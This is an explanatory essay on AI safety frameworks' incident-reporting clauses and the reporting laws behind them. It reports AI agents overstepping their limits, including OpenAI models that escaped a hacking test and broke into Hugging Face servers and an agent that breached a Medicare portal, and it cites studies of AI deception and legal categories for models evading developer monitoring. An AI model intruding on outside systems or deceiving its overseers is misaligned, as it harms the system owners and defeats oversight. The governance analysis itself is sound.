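# Whether AI safety frameworks' incident-reporting clauses are followed in practice

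## What an incident-reporting clause asks for, and what it means to follow one

An incident-reporting clause is a written commitment or duty to tell a named recipient about a defined kind of event, usually by a deadline. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and railways have long worked under such clauses, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. Some of the AI clauses are in safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer says how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Others are in laws, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Experience in other fields gives reason to ask whether people follow these clauses in practice. US doctors must by law report certain diseases to the health authorities, but *The Effect of Message Type on Physician Compliance with Disease Reporting Requirements* (Brissette, Gelberg and Grey, 2006)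 described underreporting as widespread.

It is hard to tell whether companies follow these clauses because outsiders usually cannot see an incident that nobody reports. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI knew for at least four weeks before telling the government that one of its AI agents had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal. Outsiders could measure that delay only because OpenAI did eventually give notice. When a company has reported nothing, they usually cannot tell whether it had no incidents or failed to report them.

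### The five parts of a clause

A clause has five parts: an event, a threshold, a person responsible, a recipient and a deadline. An invented example contains all of them:

> If one of the company's models enters an outside computer system without permission and reads non-public data there, the head of security will notify the national AI regulator within 72 hours of discovering it.

The event is entry without permission. It meets the reporting threshold, the condition for the clause to apply, when someone reads non-public data. The head of security must then report it to the regulator within 72 hours of discovery.

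Even so short a text can be disputed. Suppose an engineer sees a strange line in a log on Monday and a company lawyer concludes on Friday that it records an intrusion. The 72 hours end on Thursday if "discovering" means seeing the line, and on the following Monday if it means recognizing the intrusion. The European Commission's template for serious incidents also has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that it does not formally define them. They also list as unsolved when repeated failures count as one incident or as many, so a company whose model enters forty systems over a weekend may owe one report or forty.

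Whether events are counted separately or together also affects whether they reach a reporting threshold. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation criteria on ten incidents. In one, users of the image generator Grok made sexualised pictures of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Any single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the images together reached four or five. A clause applied to one event at a time would miss the case.

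A near miss is an event that could have caused the defined harm but did not. Under the invented clause, a near miss occurs when the model gets into the outside system but a safeguard cuts the connection before it reads anything private. The company does not have to report this to the regulator. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, still count near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm. Opinions differ on whether developers should have to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, favours voluntary channels in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that broad mandatory triggers would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

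Gomez and colleagues warn that if the duty to report starts only with confirmed harm, neither the developer nor the people affected may ever have enough information to trigger it. A developer may watch its model help someone with a weapon, or find that a thief has copied the model, and never learn what harm followed, because the harm happens outside its systems. The people who suffer or treat the harm do not see where it began. Gomez and colleagues propose requiring a report for a short list of events whatever the outcome, much as international health rules do for any case of smallpox. The number of reports is a real problem for near misses in general, but it is a weak objection to a list that short.

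Notification and public disclosure are also easy to confuse. Notification means telling an affected party or an authority, and public disclosure means telling everyone, for example in a published report. Under the invented clause, a company that informs the regulator on the second day complies fully even if it publishes nothing. Publishing a long and candid account on its website would not satisfy the clause if the company never wrote to the regulator. The clause doesn't mention the owner of the system that the model entered, so a company could comply fully without informing that owner.

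### Six steps from event to report

In *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002) traced the path of a workplace injury into US labour statistics as a series of steps, each of which filters out some cases. The worker has to notice the injury, connect it with the job, think it worth reporting and tell a supervisor. The supervisor then has to accept the account, and someone has to enter it in the log.

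An AI incident passes through a similar chain. The table shows what would happen to 100 events covered by the invented clause if each step had an independent 90% chance of success.

| Step | What has to happen | Events left of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitoring system or a person notices the model's connection to the outside system | 90 |
| Recognition | Staff see that it is an intrusion and not a glitch or ordinary traffic | 81 |
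| Escalation | They pass the matter up to the head of security | 73 |
| Judgement | The head of security concludes that the clause applies | 66 |
| Timely notification | The regulator has the notice within 72 hours | 59 |
| Complete description | The notice covers what the model did, where, and what data it read | 53 |

If each of the six steps in the reporting chain works 90% of the time, only about 53% of events end in a good report (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). For 90% of events to end in a good report, each step would have to work more than 98% of the time.

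These figures are illustrative, and real steps are not independent. If the same tenth of events failed at every step, 90% would get through, but only 40% would if each step stopped a different tenth. Failures in practice tend to share causes. Gomez and colleagues describe how gaps in data and definitions affect the decision to escalate, because nobody can score a harm that has no agreed category, and an unscored harm cannot cross a threshold. Similarly, a vague notion of "intrusion" would weaken recognition, escalation and judgement, while a spectacular break-in might pass all six steps. The events that get through are therefore a skewed sample. Azaroff and colleagues make this point about injuries, which become fewer and more severe at each level of the record.

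A guess of 90% for a single step may be generous for the early ones. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were operational failures of all kinds, so the figure is weak evidence about safety incidents in particular, but it shows that detection depended heavily on people noticing problems and reporting them. People often don't report problems. In one survey that Azaroff and colleagues describe, of 98 employees at several industrial sites, more than 85% had work-related illnesses or injuries and fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Many of the complaints were no doubt minor, but 30% of the workers had lost time or faced work restrictions because of theirs, and at most about one in six of that group can have made a report.

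### Breach, narrow reading, late report, no duty

When a report is missing or poor, four different things may have happened, and they call for different remedies.

The clearest way of not following a clause is to breach it, as when the head of security knows that the model read private files and does not tell the regulator. Large and well-run organisations do this too. Azaroff and colleagues recount that in 1987 the US National Academy of Sciences found serious and wilful underreporting of injuries at several of the country's largest corporations.

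A company can also technically comply with a clause by reading it narrowly. It might decide that the files the model opened were "configuration settings", not "data", and file nothing. Factories have done something similar by treating injured workers on site and classing the treatment as first aid, which keeps the injury out of the official log. How narrowly a company can read a clause depends on whether anyone with authority checks. At one plastics plant, the human resources manager counted only injuries that needed a hospital stay, cost more than $200 or led to three doctor's appointments. The company treated this as an interpretation of the rules until the federal safety regulator inspected the plant and, in 1997, cited it for a violation.

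A report may also arrive late or incomplete. The regulator might hear on the tenth day, or on the third day without learning which systems the model entered. A late notice breaks the deadline, but it belongs in a separate category because the recipient still learns of the event and can act. There is also a trade-off between speed and completeness. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished investigation will produce premature and unreliable reports. To address this, Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters label each report as initial, follow-up or final and mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. An incomplete first notice would then not count as a failure, provided that a fuller one follows.

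Last, there may have been no duty to report. If the model enters a hospital's system and changes its settings without reading any data, the event is serious, but the invented clause does not cover it. This outcome is common with AI. SB 53 requires frontier developers, roughly the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reviewed the cases in which AI agents had broken out of their intended limits and concluded at the end of November 2026 that none had clearly met that definition. When an incident falls outside the definition, a company can legally say nothing to the state, and its clean record reflects the law's scope more than the company's conduct.

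### Capture rate and the missing denominator

The natural measure of how well people follow a clause is the capture rate, the share of reportable events that they report. Public-health specialists call this sensitivity, which *Definitions of system attributes* defines as the proportion of cases that a surveillance system detects. The guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treat timeliness and data quality as separate from sensitivity, which makes sense because a system could detect every case but do so too late.

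Measuring how often an incident-reporting clause is followed requires knowing how many reportable events occurred. If a regulator holds 12 reports and there were 15 reportable events, the capture rate is 80%. If there were 120, it is 10%. The regulator can't tell these cases apart from the reports alone, so someone has to count the events independently of the people who owed the reports. A rise in reports doesn't show whether compliance has improved, either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, notes that companies that invest more in detection surface more violations, so a more careful company can easily look more dangerous.

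Statisticians can estimate a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists, a method known as capture-recapture. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021) did this with Sweden's national injury register and an insurance company's records in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*. In the simplest version of the method, suppose a regulator's file holds 60 incidents, a researcher's list holds 50, and 30 are on both. The file contains 30 of the researcher's 50 incidents, which suggests that it captures 60% of all incidents. The estimated total is therefore 60 / 0.6, or 100.

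The estimate holds only if the two lists are independent and every event is equally easy to catch. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, names these as the two assumptions that fail most often. With AI, both failures would probably bias the estimate in the same direction. Dramatic events reach both the newspapers and the regulator, and a company may file a report because a journalist has the story. This inflates the overlap between the lists and makes the capture rate look higher than it is.

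Public lists of AI incidents are a poor substitute for a full count. The entries in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, depend on who publishes, and the largest group comes from a single research site. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered cases of deceptive AI behaviour from posts on the social network X. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, by an amount nobody can determine without the developers' internal monitoring data. The companies whose compliance is in question therefore hold the best data on how many incidents there are to report. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already observed that sharing incidents shows that an organisation finds and acknowledges some of them, but that proving it has shared them all would take further mechanisms.

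Each available kind of evidence answers only part of the question. The texts of frameworks and laws establish what developers are obliged to do and which events are not covered, but not whether developers comply. A dated reconstruction of a single incident can show who knew what and when, often to the hour. Because only incidents that came to light can be reconstructed, even a large set of reconstructions can't establish how often developers comply. Outside reviewers with access to a company's logs may find what the company missed or withheld, within the limits the company set. Experiments can isolate a reason people don't report, such as fear of blame, but can't show how strong its effect is in a given company.

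Military and corporate case histories are often far more detailed, because courts and inquiries can compel testimony. They also mostly cover failures, since few people investigate a report that arrived on time. Measuring the capture rate, the share of incidents that get reported, requires comparing filed reports with an independent record. The closest study for AI is *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings. Its list of incidents depends on media coverage, it matches incidents to filings by type of risk rather than event by event, and it leaves out private companies. More reliable comparisons come from fields such as workplace injury and disease, where a hospital or an insurer happened to keep separate records.

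## What published AI safety frameworks promise about incidents

AI developers' first safety frameworks dealt mainly with capabilities, such as how much help a model would have to give with a biological weapon before the company needed stronger safeguards. Twelve developers had published a framework by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Incidents got less attention. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, looked for incident-reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and recorded "no information found" for all five.

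By July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both had an incident-reporting clause. California's SB 53, which makes a developer's published framework enforceable, had taken effect in the meantime, and both companies put their clauses in documents written to comply with it. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes this framework from its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which remains voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and also has a separate voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework.

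The table breaks each incident-reporting clause into five parts. It includes Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current version, 3.1, dates from April. The entries for Anthropic's compliance framework, Meta and xAI are based on the Future of Life Institute's summaries. "Missing" means that the clause or summary omits that part.

| Document | Event | Threshold | Person responsible | Recipient | Deadline |
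|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | AI safety incident | Left to the law and an unpublished plan | Missing; names two group companies, no officer | "Appropriate authorities" | The "required" ones, no figure |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Serious or critical incident | Left to the law | AI Incident Commander | Authorities | Left to the law |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Possible breach of the policy | Substantiated, with a material safety risk | Responsible Scaling Officer or another recipient of staff reports | Board; public notice optional | "Promptly" |
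| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Model reaches a critical capability level | Unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Missing | "Appropriate government authorities" | Missing |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Incident involving the model | "Major" | Missing | Readers of its preparedness report | Missing |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

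None of the clauses sets a deadline in hours or days. Where a developer promises to report incidents to an authority on time, it uses the deadline set by law.

### OpenAI's incident section, line by line

Section 2.6 of OpenAI's framework is two pages long and opens with the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, an internal document that OpenAI has not published. The plan covers incidents that OpenAI must report by law as well as others that it need not, and it uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making". Those definitions may well suit the staff who have to respond, but a reader of the framework can't find out what OpenAI counts as an incident. The framework also has no scale for incidents like the one it uses for capabilities. It describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of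 control, so an outsider can at least argue that a model belongs in a higher tier.

OpenAI also has a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which "may cover" some reportable events. A model breaking into another company's computers would be both an AI safety incident and a cybersecurity incident. The framework doesn't specify which plan applies in that case, or whether the same people make reporting decisions under both.

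Under "Detection and triage", OpenAI lists the ways it might learn of an incident: automated monitoring, escalation by employees, complaints from users, notification from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. A user can test one of these channels by sending in a report, but can't see what happens next. The unpublished plan contains the procedures for deciding whether the event is an incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. The framework sets no time limit for recognizing or escalating an incident.

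Under OpenAI's paragraph on investigation, response teams establish the root cause, scope and impact of an incident and contain it where necessary. Longer-term fixes follow after the investigation. OpenAI "may" also conduct a retrospective "if needed". It doesn't promise to publish the findings, the fixes or the retrospective.

Two sentences cover external reporting. In the first, OpenAI promises to analyse whether it has a legal duty to report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under voluntary commitments. In the second, it promises that if an incident "is determined to be reportable", it will gather information from the investigation and remediation for the authorities "within the required deadlines". The Frontier Model Forum warns against confusing incident response with incident reporting, because they serve different purposes. By that distinction,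 nearly all of section 2.6 is about response.

Like the invented clause, the wording leaves open what counts as discovery. California allows 15 days from discovery, and OpenAI decides whether an event is reportable only after triage and analysis. If OpenAI dates discovery from the end of that analysis, the report won't be late because of a slow investigation, however long it takes.

OpenAI's framework doesn't say who decides whether to report an incident, so an employee who thinks a report is due can't tell from it who makes that call. It does tell regulators which company is responsible for compliance: OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. The section on incidents doesn't explicitly mention the owner of a system that a model has entered, though "outreach" may include them. OpenAI issued separate disclosure rules in September 2026.

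An outsider can check a few peripheral things. OpenAI promises a public changelog within 30 days of any material update to the framework. For models under the EU AI Act, a serious incident can be a reason to update the model's safety report, but only "as appropriate" and after a new risk assessment. OpenAI will also assess the framework at least once every 12 months and draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the EU's code of practice, but it does not commit to publishing the framework assessment. A regulator that receives an incident notice can compare its date with the date of discovery, but the discovery date comes from OpenAI's own records.

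SB 53 does little to close this gap, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group says the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, but its point applies especially to a clause whose operative details are in an unpublished plan.

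### Anthropic's reports on itself

Anthropic's compliance framework is broadly similar to OpenAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, staff identify "AI events" through various channels and determine whether they are serious or critical incidents. They notify an AI Incident Commander, assemble a response team with subject-matter experts and report to authorities by the statutory deadlines. The named role improves on OpenAI's text because it specifies whom staff notify.

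Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, now in version 3.4, has a more detailed reporting process for a different kind of event, a possible breach of the policy itself. Staff can report one anonymously or under their own names to a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any substantiated breach, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will tell the board promptly and "may provide public notice".

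This internal chain is well designed. It provides a way around a manager who doesn't want to hear a complaint, and the quarterly update should bring even rejected complaints to the board's attention. But it covers only noncompliance, and an incident can happen without any, for example if a model escapes from a test environment while everyone is following the policy. The clause also covers less than it once might have. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), many of Anthropic's plans appear in a safety roadmap as public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments, and missing such a goal is hard to report as a violation.

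The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 sheet quotes a commitment in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed protections above the company's second safety level. That commitment is not among the eight in the governance section of version 3.4.

Anthropic will commission a third party roughly once a year to review whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check, for instance, whether the quarterly updates reached the board. The review will not cover substantive outcomes, and the clause does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

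It has also disclosed lapses of its own. In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still carries an entry from October 2024 on how well it had followed the first version of the policy. It listed four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the end of the required three-month interval.
- It changed the tasks in its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
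- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four failures posed minimal risk. None of them is a missed incident report, so they are indirect evidence at best, but they do show that the company was willing to publish small failures that outsiders would have had trouble finding. Anthropic began to track the gaps in technique. It dealt with the late evaluations by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, on the ground that rushing lowers quality. That reasoning may be right, but Anthropic missed a deadline and then set the next one itself, which it can't do with a deadline set by law.

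### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's clause is triggered by capabilities rather than incidents. If the company assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, and that the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities. A model could cause an incident without reaching a new level, or the reverse. Even when the condition is met, sharing is only an aim, subject to confidentiality and proprietary concerns. The company quoted this passage when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had a policy of notifying authorities about dangerous test results. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision on the whole but finds its new governance section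 thin and its external accountability limited.

Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, if the model was involved in a major incident. The update would be public, so it would reach more people than a confidential notice, but a regulator would learn of the incident only when everyone else did. Meta will also, "as appropriate", give authorities a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Those summaries cover potential harms, so they don't replace incident reports.

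The Institute found no commitment by xAI to notify governments, but it relied on a document from August 2025, and not finding a promise doesn't prove that there is none. xAI has also signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which includes commitments on serious incidents. Meta declined to sign the code. Meta's framework promises more about incidents than xAI's, but xAI has promised more if the code is counted. Microsoft has published a framework too, but it is not among the nine companies in the index.

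METR (2025) drafted a model framework, based on the EU code, that companies can use as a template for a fuller clause. It has a separate section on readiness for serious incidents.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared such information. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Forum did not disclose which firms had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared. The agreement may help rival developers defend themselves, but it does not require them to report anything to regulators or victims.

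### What the graders measured

Three groups have scored promises like these. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades.

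| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D |

Anthropic's B+ is for the information-sharing domain as a whole. "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications" is one of ten indicators in that domain, and the experts did not grade indicators separately. The other indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether its leaders have endorsed a ban on superintelligence, and whether it answered the Institute's survey. A company's grade could therefore change even if its incident reporting did not.

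The evidence under the incident indicator is also uneven. OpenAI's track record under this indicator consists of nine reports, published between February 2024 and February 2026, on disrupting malicious uses of its models. Anthropic's is similar. These reports are useful, and some are detailed, but they mostly describe misuse by criminals and foreign governments and how the company stopped it. Companies have much less reason to publish accounts of their own models misbehaving or their safeguards failing, which are the cases that test an incident-reporting clause.

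The sheet given to the experts was misleading in one place. Under OpenAI's commitments to notify governments, it lists "no policy" and cites the company's survey answer. But the survey question was about test results, specifically whether a written policy requires notifying authorities when a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk, even if the company never releases the model. OpenAI's answer is significant, but it doesn't show that the company lacked a policy on incidents. The May 2026 framework contains one, though it is thin.

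The companies' survey answers also prove little on their own, because the Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. One question asked which elements of an emergency response each company had in place, such as a documented plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, a live drill in the past year, and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. The Chinese developer Z.ai ticked every element, though it has no published safety framework and its overall grade was D-. It may well be better prepared than its grade suggests, or it may have ticked elements it doesn't have. OpenAI described its arrangements in prose and gave the example of withdrawing an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model, while Anthropic referred the Institute to its published documents. Google DeepMind said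 in the survey that it had fully implemented its framework, but the Institute's grading sheet lists the implementation as "in progress".

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the Institute uses for its safety-frameworks domain, published a study of twelve companies' frameworks. It scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%, so a few weak frameworks don't explain the low scores. The criteria cover all of risk management, from identifying risks to governing them, and incident reporting is a small part of that. The study predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, so its scores for those two companies don't account for either.

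The third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers older promises. It used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House had obtained from AI developers from 2023 on. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for "third-party reporting" was 34%, but that commitment was to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in AI systems, for example by paying bounties. An incident-reporting clause is supposed to make the company itself report to someone outside, so the 34% can't be used as a rate of compliance with such clauses.

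All three studies score companies on what they have written or made public. This is worth measuring because staff can hardly follow a clause that doesn't say whom to notify, and a vague threshold makes a narrow reading easier to defend. But the studies count conduct only when it becomes public. The Institute came closest to grading conduct with a new indicator for 2026, which covers major safety incidents and how companies responded to them, but it also relies on publicly reported cases. If a developer notified a regulator three weeks late and neither disclosed it, the developer's grades would stay the same.

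## What the law requires developers to report

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to report incidents to the authorities by the deadlines the law sets, so the strength of their clauses depends on those laws. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will follow in 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of their intended limits.

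### California's SB 53

SB 53 places the duty to report on frontier developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model doesn't have to be on the market. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as "large" and has further duties, such as publishing a framework.

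The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

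A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

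Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Legislators responded to opponents' concerns about an earlier draft by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It has only 24 hours if it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. This faster report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. For example, if a model escapes its developer's control in a hospital's network and could harm patients but has not yet hurt anyone,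 the developer has no loss-of-control incident to report.

The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, so if a model enters a company's systems, that company could notify Cal OES itself. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

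Failure to report can cost a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), mentions only large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report. It also covers large developers that fail to comply with their own published frameworks, so OpenAI could be fined for ignoring its incident-response procedures even if the incident was not reportable. California's attorney general enforces the penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

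The public can't see these reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The exemption also covers reports from employees and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. CalMatters, a Californian news site, notes that because of the anonymity, the public won't learn which models were involved.

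### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definition of a reportable incident as essentially the same as California's. CalMatters reported that Governor Kathy Hochul credited California's SB 53 as the basis for the RAISE Act, which she signed in December 2025, and that New York planned to rewrite much of the act to match California's wording.

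The shorter deadline will speed up some reports, but it won't make any additional events reportable. An intrusion that falls outside California's definition in 2026 would probably also fall outside New York's and Illinois's in 2027.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". According to Kodama and Chen, these include any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Providers must include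 possible corrective measures in the report and, where appropriate, also send it to national authorities.

Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
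- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition is broader than California's. A breach of fundamental rights counts even if nobody is hurt, and property damage must be serious but doesn't have to exceed $1 billion. The definition is also vaguer. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or loosely defined, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures have complained about the confusion.

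"Without undue delay" is vague too. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act, sets specific deadlines. The table compares them with the American states' deadlines.

| Source of the duty | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
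| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

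After the initial notice, signatories to the Code must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list corrective measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, but it must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

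Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the Code mentions them three times. Signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can be a reason to reassess a framework or update a model's report. The duty to notify the AI Office covers only serious incidents.

Companies that sign the Code also recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis argues that this removes a reason to classify an ambiguous event as too minor to report. The provision probably helps, but reporting can still have consequences. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

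The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, while California's limit stays at $1 million per violation. An industry executive interviewed by Help Net Security expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

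The AI Office can also formally request information from model providers. It sent its first requests on August 29, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. These powers make it harder for a provider to withhold information about an incident once the AI Office suspects one.

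### The Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI models reached the open internet during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On August 10, a Cal OES official told state legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. That is easy to confirm for three of the law's four incident categories.

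The category for stolen or altered weights does not apply. The models took credentials and code, but there are no reports that they took a frontier model's weights. The category also covers only theft or alteration that results in death or bodily injury.

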